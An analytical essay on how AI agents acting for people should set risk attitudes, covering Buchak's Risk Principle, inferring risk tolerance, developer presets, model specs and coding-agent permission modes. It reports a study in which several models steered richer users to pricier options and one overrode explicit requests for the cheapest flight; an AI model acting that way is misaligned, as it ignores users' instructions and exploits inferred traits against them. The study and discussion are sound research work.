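The evidence on how people decide for others is more mixed. *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* reviews research finding that people typically take the same risks with money for others as for themselves, and take more risks for others in relationship decisions with little at stake. In situations where people valued risk-taking, they also judged a cautious choice more inappropriate when someone made it for another person than when they made it for themselves. These findings don't show how people should decide, but they matter for an argument that relies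 on common practice. Buchak's shoulder and seatbelt examples both involve physical harm, and intuitions about them may not apply to a savings account.

The seatbelt example doesn't isolate caution about risk either, because a crash without a seatbelt is so much worse than a short delay that even a risk-neutral driver would probably fix the belts. Thoma's choice between a certain loss of two years of life and a 10% chance of losing eighteen is a better test. If the patient is unconscious and nobody knows their attitude to risk, then under the cautious default the doctor should choose the certain loss. But it is far from obvious that a doctor who chose the gamble, which has the smaller average loss, would have wronged the patient. The carpool example shows that one needs permission to put people in serious danger, but it gives much less support to using the most cautious reasonable attitude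 for every choice.

### More than one principal

As Mogensen points out, the Risk Principle strictly covers only choices for one individual, but agents also work for couples with joint savings and teams with a shared drive. Even if everyone is equally cautious, the agent could combine their outcomes before allowing for risk, or allow for each person's risk before combining the results.

Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, shows that both methods can go wrong if the decision-maker also gives extra weight to whoever is worse off, as Buchak recommends for social policy. Nebel's example has two people, Cat and Dan, and two equally likely states. The decision-maker gives the worse state three quarters of the weight when comparing states, and gives the worse-off person three quarters when comparing people.

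| Option | State 1: Cat | State 1: Dan | State 2: Cat | State 2: Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 32 | 32 | 56 | 24 |
| Y | 32 | 28 | 60 | 32 |
| Z | 24 | 32 | 56 | 32 |

Cat and Dan both prefer Y to X, but an agent that combines their outcomes before allowing for risk would choose X. It would score X at 32 in both states and Y at 29 in state 1 and 39 in state 2, which makes Y worth only 31.5 after allowing for risk. An agent that allows for each person's risk before combining their outcomes would choose Y over X, as they both prefer. But it would choose Z over Y, because Z is worth 32 to each of them, while Y is worth 39 to Cat and only 29 to Dan. Y nevertheless turns out better than Z in either state. In state 1 the better-off person has 32 under both options, and the other has 28 under Y but 24 under Z. In state 2 Cat has more under Y and Dan has the same. Nebel adds that this agent would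 even turn down a free chance to learn which state it was in, because it would then choose Y.

Mogensen thinks the reasons behind the Risk Principle favour assessing each person's risk before adding up welfare across people. In Mogensen's example, one plan gives Afryea a million dollars for certain and Beom-seok a 10% chance of five million. The other gives Afryea an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing, while Beom-seok gets an 11% chance of one million. Both people are risk-avoidant and prefer the first plan. But a single draw decides both people's prizes, and for any given draw the two plans pay the same pair of prizes, though sometimes with the recipients swapped. An agent that added up their welfare first would therefore be indifferent between the plans.

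The philosopher Richard Pettigrew would instead merge the group's risk attitudes into one, with extra weight for the more cautious members, and apply it to the group's total welfare. He argues that we need to justify only this merged attitude to the people affected, not every choice that follows from it. Mogensen replies that if someone picked the plan Afryea and Beom-seok both liked less, this approach would give them no good explanation, because the two plans tie on total welfare whatever risk attitude one applies. Mogensen's reply seems right for an agent that works for a couple, who would be baffled if it overrode a preference they shared.

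It is harder to know what to do when members of a group disagree about risk. Buchak considers a rule that the group may take only risks every member would accept, but doesn't commit to it because it ignores the preferences of the bolder members.

### Using the principle in an agent

The principle applies unchanged to an AI agent that acts for one person, doesn't know their risk attitude, can roughly estimate the outcomes and their probabilities, and has a safe alternative. For example, an agent that finds an old folder with a 2% chance of being wanted should keep it. If the folder held the owner's thesis, the owner would deserve an explanation whether a person or a program deleted it. The principle would also let an agent invest cautiously for a client whose risk tolerance it didn't know, which the UK's suitability rules would not allow.

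An agent that makes many small choices should not apply a cautious default to each one separately. Buchak compares a coin flip that pays ten dollars or nothing with a guaranteed four dollars. If we treat the dollars as utilities, a person with the risk function r(p) = p² values one flip at 2.50 and refuses it. The same person values a hundred flips at about 472, more than the guaranteed 400, because the wins and losses largely even out. Buchak therefore recommends evaluating a series of choices as a whole. An agent that refused every small gamble in an afternoon's work could leave its principal worse off than even a very cautious person would want, apart from the practical drawbacks of caution. Whether a developer may pool risks across many users is a separate question.

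Doing nothing is sometimes the risky option. Suppose an agent can rebook a cancelled flight now at a cost of 30, or wait for a free seat with a 10% chance that the principal misses a wedding, a loss of 200. The expected loss from waiting is 20, so a risk-neutral principal would wait. For a risk-averse principal with r(p) = p², waiting is as bad as a certain loss of 38, so the cautious choice is to rebook. An agent programmed to do nothing when in doubt would wrongly wait.

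The agent could work that out only because it knew the probability. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) criticises Buchak's theory of justice for relying on probabilities that nobody could know. Weithman doesn't criticise the Risk Principle, but an agent that uses it faces the same difficulty, because it has to apply *r* to some probability. With maximin, the agent would need to know only the worst outcomes, but Buchak has ruled maximin out. If an agent has no idea whether the chance of missing the wedding is 1% or 30%, it can't use the principle to decide whether to buy the ticket.

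The cautious default also gives no guidance when the agent doesn't know which loss the principal would mind more. For example, if a failing disk is full of private letters, uploading them to a cloud service might let a stranger read them, but leaving them where they are might mean the owner loses them for good. Risk-weighted utility starts from the worst outcome, and the agent can't tell which one is worse. Buchak's default covers only the risk attitude, and she says there is no default for what people value.

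A milder version of this problem arises with money. Suppose the client with 100,000 and no other assets had r(p) = p² and counted each extra pound as equally valuable. An even chance of ending with 150,000 or 70,000 would then be worth 90,000 to them. If they had the same r but valued money logarithmically (γ = 1 in the earlier example), it would be worth only about 84,700. The agent would still have to find out or guess which kind of client it had.

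A good enough guess about the client's risk attitude might also let the agent depart from the default. Critics have suggested using the average attitude of people of the same age, sex or nationality. Buchak isn't sure whether this is justified, but she replies that the principle can allow for it, because if such information is good evidence of what the person would choose, it counts towards knowing their attitude. She also leaves open whether the principle should require knowledge, consent or merely sufficient evidence. That choice matters a great deal for an agent that has read years of someone's email and bank statements.

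## The case for estimating the person's risk tolerance

When someone types "invest this sensibly," an agent that has read years of their email and bank statements may already know that their pension is mostly in shares, or that last month they asked what a crash would do to their savings. Proponents of estimating argue that the agent should combine such evidence into its best guess about the person's risk tolerance and act on that guess. Asking would make the person repeat what their records may already show, and a cautious default would ignore any evidence that is inconclusive.

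Estimating a person's risk tolerance is most attractive when the person can't be asked, as with an unconscious patient. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) built an agent on the language model GPT-4o to stand in for patients in decisions about resuscitation. Fifteen participants trained it on their preferences and then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. They agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time. Sim and colleagues cite research in which human proxies misstated patients' wishes in about a third of cases. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the participants had only just told the agent what they wanted. But the usual alternative is a relative's guess, so an agent's estimate could be useful even if it is imperfect.

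### What a portfolio reveals

Past choices look like the best evidence, and for investments there is a standard way to read them. Suppose someone divides their wealth between a safe asset and shares. Let *w* be the fraction in shares, *m* the excess return they expect (how much more shares will earn than the safe asset) and σ the volatility, or standard deviation, of the return on shares. A common model has them choose *w* to maximise *wm* − ½γ*w*²σ². The reward grows in proportion to *w* but the penalty for risk grows with its square, so beyond some point more shares aren't worth it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

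$$w=\frac{m}{\gamma\sigma^2},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \gamma=\frac{m}{w\sigma^2}$$

For an investor with 60% in shares, an expected excess return of 5% and a volatility of 18%, γ is 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.0324), or about 2.6. A client with 100,000 should refuse an even chance of 150,000 or 70,000 if γ is above 1.34, so an agent that trusted this estimate would turn the gamble down.

The agent can get only one of the three numbers in this calculation from the holdings. The expected return should be the investor's own estimate, which the agent can't see. If the investor expected shares to earn only 2% more than the safe asset, the same 60% would imply a γ of about 1.0, and they should take the gamble. The fraction in shares also has to be measured against all their wealth. If the agent sees an account of 100,000 with 60% in shares, but the investor has another 500,000 in safe assets elsewhere,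 the true fraction is 10% and γ is about 15.

The investor may hold 60% in shares only because an employer's pension scheme put them into a 60% fund by default. Or they may have chosen 50% years ago and done nothing since. If their shares have gained 50% while their other assets kept the same value, they now hold 60%. Their original choice implied a γ of 3.1, so the current 60% makes them look more willing to take risk than they were when they chose. Ignorance can distort the estimate even more. If the client with 100,000 in a current account owns nothing else, *w* is zero and no finite γ fits. An agent that took this literally would conclude that the client could never accept any risk, when they may just not know how to buy a fund.

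Trading costs also affect the estimate. Cha, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data*, derive a version of the formula for many assets that subtracts these costs from expected returns. In the example above, a cost of 1% a year would lower the investor's γ from 2.6 to about 2.1, so an agent that ignored it would overestimate the investor's risk aversion. They show that costs and risk aversion can be estimated together, but only from portfolios observed under sufficiently varied market conditions, and most people's savings records contain few deliberate decisions of any kind.

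### Working backwards from decisions

The portfolio formula is a simple case of inverse optimisation, which starts with a person's decision and looks for preferences that would make it the best one. Yu, Wang and Dong (2020), in *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization*, search for the level of risk tolerance at which a model's ideal portfolio comes closest to the investor's actual one, and they update the estimate as new prices and holdings arrive. They assume that investors are rational and hold nearly optimal portfolios.

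When Yu and colleagues generated portfolios from known risk tolerances, their method recovered the values almost exactly. This confirms that the mathematics works, but the simulated investors were designed to choose optimally. The other tests used portfolios from a trading program and ten years of mutual fund holdings, neither of which represents the choices of savers who can't remember which fund they are in.

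Inverse reinforcement learning does something similar for a series of actions in a changing situation. Most versions assume that people care only about the average result. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, dropped this assumption and tested their method on ten people in a driving simulator. Each participant had to follow a car as closely as possible without hitting it, while every 1.5 seconds the car randomly braked, accelerated, changed lanes or did nothing new. The method learned from one minute of driving and predicted the next. For one very cautious driver, who stayed about six car lengths back, its predictions were about 22% better than those of a risk-neutral model.

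The method represents caution as a tendency to act as if bad events were more likely than they are. The lead car braked 30% of the time, but the cautious driver behaved as if it braked between 50% and 85% of the time. Since nobody had told the participants the true odds, this driver may have disliked the risk of a crash or overestimated it. An agent acting for the driver would need to know which, because it should respect a dislike of crashes but correct a mistaken belief.

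Many combinations of beliefs and preferences explain the same behaviour equally well, because an observer has to infer more than they can see. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the unknowns are the person's rewards, their beliefs about what each action leads to, and how much they discount the future. With just two situations and two possible actions, the paper's formula gives 11 unknown numbers and only 2 observed ones. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, adds that if a model leaves out a relevant circumstance, the preferences it infers may partly reflect that circumstance. For example, a traveller who always reaches the airport three hours early may hate missing flights, or may depend on a bus that runs twice a day.

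*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) simplifies the problem by assuming that the observer already knows what the person values and that the person acts optimally, so only their risk attitude is unknown. Even then, the paper proves that behaviour in one setting does not generally identify that attitude, and that two attitudes that fit the behaviour perfectly can require different choices in a new setting. Observing the person in many settings can solve this, though the proof assumes that the observer sees their best choices in every possible setting of a given size. Choices without uncertainty don't help, because people with the same values make the same choices whatever their risk attitudes.

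An agent can't easily infer someone's risk tolerance from their old deletions. An owner who deleted a folder last year may have been willing to risk losing something, or may have known that the folder was worthless. The agent can't tell which from the record unless it also knows how sure the owner was and how much harm a mistake would have done.

### Acting on an uncertain estimate

Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for people who choose inconsistently because they are tired, unsure of their attitude to risk or nearly indifferent between the options. Their method starts with a fixed list of risk types, each with equal probability. The person then chooses between pairs of portfolios, and each answer updates the probabilities. Liu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the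 error shrinks exponentially with the number of questions. The method depends on the list including a suitable type and on being able to select the questions, which an agent reading old bank statements can't do.

A list of types with probabilities is still better than a single number, because overestimating and underestimating a person's risk tolerance may not be equally bad. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 75% chance that the client with 100,000 has a γ of 1 and a 25% chance that they have a γ of 3. Its best single guess is 1, which favours the gamble. But the gamble is worth about 2,500 more than the sure amount to a client with a γ of 1, and about 10,300 less to one with a γ of 3. Weighted by the probabilities, gambling loses the client about 700. If the agent gives equal weight to a pound gained or lost in either case, it should gamble only if it is at least 81% sure that γ is 1.

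So an agent that estimates a client's risk tolerance may often act cautiously without adopting Buchak's principle. It would be less cautious than an agent following her principle when it had strong evidence that the client was willing to take risks, and that evidence would be its reason for the difference.

### Three ways to fit an agent to its user

Clatterbuck and colleagues examine three ways to calibrate an agent to its user's risk attitude: imitation, direct instruction and preference modelling. An agent that learns by imitation can either copy the user's past behaviour or try to infer the reasons for it, as in inverse reinforcement learning. An investment agent could learn from the user's trades, which are useful evidence because they are the same kind of decision the agent will make. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn, however, that the agent may infer too much from these trades. If a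 user bought one of fifty available funds, the agent may conclude that they rejected the other forty-nine, when they had looked at only two. They suggest asking the user a follow-up question, such as how satisfied they were with a trade.

A user can directly tell the agent how to behave, for instance by asking it to book a restaurant and "be risk averse". This is easy, but it works only if users know their own attitude to risk and can describe it. Models tend to apply instructions too broadly, so a remark about restaurants might affect how the agent invests. The agent might also pick up clues from the user's wording. A user who keeps asking about the worst case may be risk-averse, but Clatterbuck and colleagues know of no research on how risk attitudes show up in ordinary language. Such questions may instead come from someone who has already decided to take the risk and wants to prepare for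 it.

In preference modelling, the user compares or rates options and the agent learns a function that predicts their answers. In one example from Clatterbuck and colleagues, the user chooses between two journeys. The one with a long layover has a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and a 60% chance of taking 16. The one with a short layover has a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and a 60% chance of taking 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so for someone who minds every hour equally, the choice reveals only their attitude to risk. A user has to make many such comparisons before the agent can learn much, and the results may not carry over to other decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that comparisons identify preferences only over the range of options they cover.

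Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that hypothetical gambles measure risk attitudes well enough. They would rather ask users to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and use the rating to assign one of five broad profiles. The agent would get a user with the most cautious profile to the airport six hours before an international flight, and a user with the boldest profile one hour before. It could then adjust the profile as it observed the user, but only within one area of life, so a willingness to risk tight flight connections would not affect how it handled their pension. They predict that matching users to ready-made profiles may work better than learning alone. That seems sensible because ordinary behaviour reveals so little about risk tolerance, though the agent would have to ask the user at least one question to get the initial rating.

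### Averages and stereotypes

When an agent knows almost nothing about a person, it can start from the average for people like them. The UK's targeted support rules already allow firms to make reasonable assumptions about a group of customers. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention research in which women were on average more risk-averse than men, though they note that some people doubt this finding. An agent could use such differences to set its first estimate, then revise it as it learns more.

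One objection to estimating risk tolerance from group averages is that it treats people as stereotypes. Suppose an agent puts less of women's savings into shares because women are more cautious on average. A woman who would have accepted more risk may then retire poorer than a man with the same preferences, because of what other women prefer. Clatterbuck and colleagues raise this worry about unequal advantages, and add that if too much risk wrongs people more than too much caution, an agent shouldn't just match the average.

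The gain in accuracy from using separate averages for men and women may also be small. If risk aversion followed a bell curve with the same spread in both sexes, and the average for women were 0.3 standard deviations higher, a randomly chosen woman would be more cautious than a randomly chosen man only about 58% of the time. Even a little evidence about the individual could easily be more informative. An average for the whole population seems a better place to start, because it avoids unequal treatment by sex and loses little accuracy.

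### When an agent infers that the user can pay

An agent that infers personal traits can also use them against the person. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested this with wealth in about 325,000 runs. They created 32 fictional users, all named Alex, who differed in their finances, jobs, health, recent life events and neighbourhoods. Thirteen models recommended flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans and doctoral programmes in computer science, choosing five options from a fixed list of 200 in each category. The wording of the requests did not reveal the user's wealth. Depending on the run, the agent could look up the user's profile, could read some or all of their ten emails, or had no information about them. The researchers then compared the average price of the recommendations for rich and poor users.

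Eight of the thirteen models consistently recommended more expensive options to richer users. Recommendations shifted more for rich users than for poor users. Compared with flights recommended by agents that knew nothing about the user, those recommended to rich users cost $85 more on average, and those recommended to poor users cost $51 less. Recommended insurance cost $172 a month more for rich users and $14 a month less for poor users.

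Some of the requests were explicitly for the cheapest option. The table shows the dollar gap between rich and poor users for three of the models.

| Model | Flights, all requests | Insurance per month, all requests | Flights, when asked for the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 198 | 284 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 177 | 217 | 208 |
| GPT-5 | 107 | 191 | 21 |

When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones, so its guess about the user overrode the request. The other two models mostly followed the instruction. It is harder to fault the agent when users stated no preference about price, since richer people may well want a more comfortable flight. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge this, but their study can't settle the question because its users were fictional.

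The experiment concerns wealth, but its insurance results also bear on risk tolerance. Richer users tended to get plans with lower deductibles, the amount a patient pays before the insurer starts paying. Richer people can more easily afford a large medical bill, so on risk capacity alone they need that protection less. The models seem to have responded to what users could pay for a plan rather than to the losses they could absorb. An agent that inferred a high risk tolerance might make a similar mistake by treating a person's ability to absorb a loss as a desire to take risks.

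Hiding data from the agent only partly solves the problem. Blocking users' financial details almost eliminated the gap in the more capable models. Blocking other details did not reliably help, and GPT-5.5's insurance gap rose from $122 to $171 a month when it could not see users' jobs. Agents with no access to the profile could also infer a user's wealth from emails. Claude Opus 4.8's gap in flight prices was larger after it opened two emails ($248) than after it read all ten ($59).

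An agent that estimates risk tolerance needs financial details to judge how much the person can afford to lose, but it would have to ignore them when choosing a plane seat. In the experiment, firm numerical limits constrained agents better than general wishes did. When users set a maximum price, the gap between rich and poor users came close to zero for most of the capable models, although not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

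## The case for risk levels set by the developer

An agent doesn't have to infer a user's risk tolerance if its developer has already decided how much risk it will take. The developer can build in one risk attitude, or let the user pick from a short menu such as "cautious", "balanced" and "bold". Users don't have to share financial records such as bank statements, and two people who choose the same setting and type the same instruction get the same treatment. But any preset level will be wrong for some users, so supporters need a reason for the developer to choose beyond its being easier than finding out what each user wants.

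### Representatives and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that whether an agent should match its user's attitude to risk depends on its role. A *proxy agent* represents its user, as a lawyer or personal assistant does. If it writes emails and arranges meetings in the user's name, other people will treat its decisions as the user's own, so it should take risks as the user would. An *off-the-shelf tool* only has to produce good results. Doctors and travel agents are closer to this model, because their clients want them to get something done and don't need them to act as the clients themselves would.

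The tool and proxy models also differ on whether people care about risk itself or only about results. Under the tool model, someone who always reaches the airport three hours early is only using a strategy for catching planes, and an agent may use a different one. But if they hate arriving with little time to spare even when they make the flight, they need an agent that acts as their proxy and is as cautious as they are.

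Users can predict what a proxy will do because they know themselves, but with a tool they have to rely on its track record, and they control the risk by choosing between tools. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this choice to picking from the short list of funds in a workplace pension, and reproduce three model portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab, with hypothetical past results.

| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
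|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Bonds | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Cash | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Annualised return | 8.1% | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| Maximum loss | 14.0% | 32.3% | 44.4% |

A saver who has never heard of γ can see from this table roughly how each choice might affect them. The experts who drew it up also excluded portfolios that are all shares or all bonds.

A developer could offer several agents, each with a fixed risk attitude. It could also use one risk level for everything, or vary the level by task and stakes, so that the agent takes more risk with a restaurant booking than with a pension. Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards broad risk classes, such as their five profiles, mainly because they don't think the available measurements are reliable enough for finer ones. That argument would weaken if measurement improved, and it doesn't show that people are wrong to want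 a proxy for their own risk attitudes.

### The moral proxy problem

Another argument for a preset level would hold even if developers could measure each user's attitude perfectly. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, starts from the idea that an AI agent that can't bear moral responsibility must be acting on behalf of some human. It is often unclear which human, and Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. The agent might act for its user, for the kind of professional it replaces, or for a designer or regulator who controls thousands of agents at once. Thoma uses "proxy" more broadly than Clatterbuck and colleagues do, because in her sense an agent can be a proxy for its own developer.

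Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. Many human coordinators would save the one, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But whoever programs the centre is deciding every case of this kind. Over 100 independent cases, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

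In another of her cases, a self-driving car that stays in its lane has a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A human driver might reasonably stay in lane to rule out two deaths. A designer who settles 100,000 such cases at once can expect about 300 deaths from staying in lane and about 200 from changing lanes.

Thoma concludes that an agent acting for its user should sometimes be risk-averse, and might need a risk setting that the user can adjust. If the agent acts for its designer, it should be risk-neutral in each choice. These two attitudes are consistent because the user faces one choice and the designer faces thousands. So a developer has to decide whom the agent acts for before deciding how cautious to make it.

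### A hundred bets

For example, suppose an agent can take a monetary bet with equal chances of winning 1,000 and losing 750. The average gain is 125, but someone who takes the bet once has a 50% chance of losing 750.

Over 100 independent bets, the expected gain is 12,500. The bettor ends up behind only with 42 wins or fewer, since 43 wins bring in 43,000 and the 57 losses cost 42,750. The chance of ending up behind is about 7%, and over 1,000 bets it falls to a few in a million. As in Buchak's example of a hundred coin flips, an agent that refused every bet would serve its principal badly, provided the principal could survive a bad run.

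This result requires the bets to be independent. Suppose they all depend on the market. In a good year each bet has a 60% chance of winning and in a bad year 40%, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. A single bet still wins half the time, and 100 bets in the same year still gain 12,500 on average, but the chance of an overall loss is about 35%. Going from 100 to 1,000 bets raises that chance to about 48%, because each bet loses 50 on average in a bad year.

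Thoma's examples assume that risks are independent, but many of the risks an agent takes are not. Share funds tend to fall together, and users of the same agent share its mistakes. If the agent is wrong about which files are safe to delete, it may be wrong on thousands of computers in the same week, whereas a thousand human assistants would make different mistakes. A developer may therefore have a reason to be more cautious than any single user, which is the opposite of what Thoma's examples suggest.

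The conclusion also changes when each bet falls on a different person. Suppose 100 users take one independent bet each. The developer's total is the same as before, with an expected gain of 12,500 and a 7% chance of an overall loss. But about fifty users lose 750, and the winners don't compensate them, so each user still faces the full risk of a single bet. A user with a γ of 1 should take the bet if they have more than 3,000 and refuse it if they have less. If all 100 users have a γ of 1 and only 2,000 each, every one of them should refuse, even though the developer's expected gain and chance of loss are unchanged.

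Thoma acknowledges a related problem with expected utility: it ignores how risks are distributed. If one of two people must suffer a harm, expected utility is the same whether the agent picks the victim or tosses a coin, though the coin seems fairer. She sets this problem aside, and it barely weakens her rescue case. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the four victims has a 25% chance of rescue under the cautious policy and 37.5% under the bolder one, so even a timid person should want the bolder one. This reasoning doesn't extend to the users with 2,000 each. A developer may pool risks across users when the policy improves each person's own prospects, but a good total across users isn't enough to justify a one-off gamble with someone's savings.

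### The rules developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave and use them in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. OpenAI writes many of these defaults down in advance because a model rarely knows a user's full situation, and because written defaults let people predict what the model will do. OpenAI also argues that intelligence alone can't settle trade-offs between values. That is a good argument for explicit risk levels, since a smarter agent will estimate the odds better but still won't know which gambles its user would accept.

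Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model that receives an ambiguous request should generally assume that the user's goals and preferences resemble those of "an average, reasonable human being", and it should avoid trivial questions. The rules for agents are stricter. If the user's goals or values are unclear, an agent should err on the side of caution and minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. It should prefer steps it can undo, and it should consider making a backup or doing a trial run before a step it can't undo.

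In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. The assistant offers to show them the list of newsletters first, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. The user gets a tidy inbox either way, so they lose little from the assistant's caution.

Taken alone, a rule to minimise irreversible costs would stop an agent from ever deleting anything. OpenAI says that models should balance it against other aims, such as finishing the task quickly and effectively, but the weight each aim gets depends on the user's risk attitude. Its closest guidance on this weighting covers unclear trade-offs between side effects, cost, speed and quality, where the agent should clarify the user's preference when practical. If it is still unsure, it should make reasonable assumptions, choose something acceptable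 across the plausible scenarios, and avoid significant risks that the user hasn't approved. In practice this is close to Buchak's Risk Principle, because the plausible user who is hardest to satisfy will usually be cautious.

For longer tasks, the agent and user should agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the agent may do, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and check. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant proposes a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for making the bookings, then waits for approval. The user can judge those figures without describing their attitude to risk. OpenAI added the rules on scope and side effects in September 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated the document again in December 2025 and August 2026. Its summaries of those updates mention no change to these rules, but both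 updates included small edits that it didn't list.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude, the company's model, should act on the most plausible interpretation of what people want, without assuming too much about what they "really" want. It should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. The document treats too much caution as a real drawback and rejects the idea that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe. Anthropic also expects to provide more detailed guidance for agents that work with greater autonomy.

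Businesses that build products on Claude can change its defaults within limits set by Anthropic, and users can change them further within limits set by the business. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be warier of instructions that unlock non-default behaviour than of instructions to be more conservative. A developer who applied this principle to risk levels would make them easier for a user to lower than to raise. That seems sensible when the agent can't tell who is giving the instruction, but it would frustrate a bold investor who has to keep proving they mean it.

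### Permission modes as a menu

Many coding agents already offer a menu like this. In a typical set of permission modes, one might let the agent only read files and propose changes, another might let it edit files but make it ask before running commands, and a third might let it do everything without asking. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has selected "auto-apply code" in a coding app asks the agent to fix a memory leak. The agent changes the code directly because the setting already allows it to.

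Choosing a mode is probably the closest many users come to stating a risk tolerance. Unlike an answer to a questionnaire, the choice affects their own work. But like any permission, a mode doesn't specify how likely or how damaging a mistake the user would accept.

Suppose someone turns on the most permissive mode for a project in which they can reverse any bad edit in ten minutes. If one edit in a hundred is bad, fixing mistakes takes an average of six seconds per edit, less time than it takes to read an approval request. A month later, the mode is still on and the agent is about to clear a database that would take 80 hours to rebuild. If the chance of a mistake is again 1%, the average loss is 48 minutes, or 480 times as much. The user accepted the earlier risk when they chose the mode, but they may never have thought about this one.

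OpenAI's rules suggest that the mode does not extend to the database, even though the user literally let the agent run any command. Under those rules, the user and the agent must both understand the scope, the agent should minimise irreversible side effects even within it, and every scope must have a time limit, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new one. This seems right. A mode chosen once should cover later cases in which the possible loss is about as large, and as easy to repair, as the losses the user had in mind. For anything much worse, the agent should ask again.

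But the agent then has to recognise when a loss is much worse, and a menu was meant to make that kind of judgement unnecessary. Developers could make this easier by basing the modes on reversibility. One mode might allow any change that the software can undo and require approval for everything else.

Even then, the user's choice of mode is weak evidence of how they feel about risk in general. They may have chosen the most permissive one because they were tired of approving requests, or because the agent was working on a spare copy of the project. Neither reason suggests they would risk losing the only copy.

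### Users outside the menu

Anyone who thinks agents should defer to their users will object that a menu overrules people whose attitude to risk isn't on it. How much this matters depends on how far their attitude is from those on the menu. A client with 100,000 to invest and a γ of 3.5 would ideally hold 44% in shares, if we treat the bonds and cash in Schwab's portfolios as safe and assume as before that shares earn 5% more than the safe asset with a volatility of 18%. Schwab's conservative portfolio has only 30% in shares, but the difference is worth just 110 a year to this client.

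A client with a γ of 15 wants about 10% in shares, and would be better off with no shares at all than with the conservative portfolio, by the equivalent of about 690 a year. A bold client with a γ of about 1.5 wants everything in shares, and loses only about 130 a year with the aggressive portfolio. The menu would cost a bold client as much as it costs the very cautious one only if the bold client wanted to borrow heavily to buy shares. So a short menu does little harm to people who fall between its options, and a developer could prevent much of the harm to very cautious people by adding an option with no risk.

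Some people object to preset levels even when the drawbacks are small. Thoma discusses writers who think mandatory ethics settings in self-driving cars would be paternalistic. Another objection is that companies should stay neutral on questions about which reasonable people disagree, such as how much risk to take. On paternalism, Thoma replies that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to make. People clearly have the right to decide how to invest their own savings, but not how much danger to impose on pedestrians. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that nobody should build a self-driving car to suit an owner who likes to drive 30 miles an hour over the limit.

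Users may even want the developer to overrule them when their agents affect one another. Each owner of a self-driving car might choose a setting that protects the people inside but puts everyone else at greater risk, although all of them would prefer that nobody did. They would have a selfish reason to support a mandatory setting. This argument doesn't apply to an agent that only tidies its user's files.

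A developer can also point out that limiting the agent doesn't limit the user. As Clatterbuck and colleagues note, a financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to help. The client can still buy it alone. That is a fair answer as long as people can easily do the job themselves, but it will become less convincing if they come to depend on agents for most of their financial transactions.

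A developer that sets the level also takes on more responsibility for the losses. Thoma thinks it would be unfair to hold users responsible for an agent's choice if they had no control over the agent's design and the choice makes sense only when combined with many others. If a risk-neutral policy costs a user 750, the developer can't fairly reply that the policy made money across all its users. After a Google self-driving car hit a bus in 2016, the company accepted some responsibility. Clatterbuck and colleagues think that was appropriate, because Google monitored the car and adjusted how it drove, while the person inside couldn't supervise it.

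## How well risk tolerance can be measured

Whether an agent asks about a principal's risk tolerance, estimates it or offers a menu, it needs the principal to have a fairly stable attitude to risk and needs a way to find out what that attitude is. Researchers call finding out what people prefer elicitation. Economists have mostly done this by watching people choose between gambles for money, because they distrust what people say about themselves, while psychologists have mostly asked people to describe themselves. Asking has worked better, though a single answer is still an unreliable guide to a person's risk tolerance.

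### Lotteries, menus and a scale from 0 to 10

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, had people make ten choices between two lotteries. Lottery A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and lottery B pays $3.85 or $0.10. In both lotteries, the chance of the higher prize is 10% in the first choice and rises by ten points with each choice, so in the tenth B pays $3.85 for certain. Most people start with A and switch to B once, and the later they switch, the more risk-averse they are. Someone who cares only about the average payout chooses A four times. Someone who chooses A six times has a γ between 0.41 and 0.68, assuming they consider only the prize money and not their other wealth. The most risk-averse category covers every γ above 1.37, so the list couldn't distinguish a client with a γ of 1.5 from one with a γ of 15.

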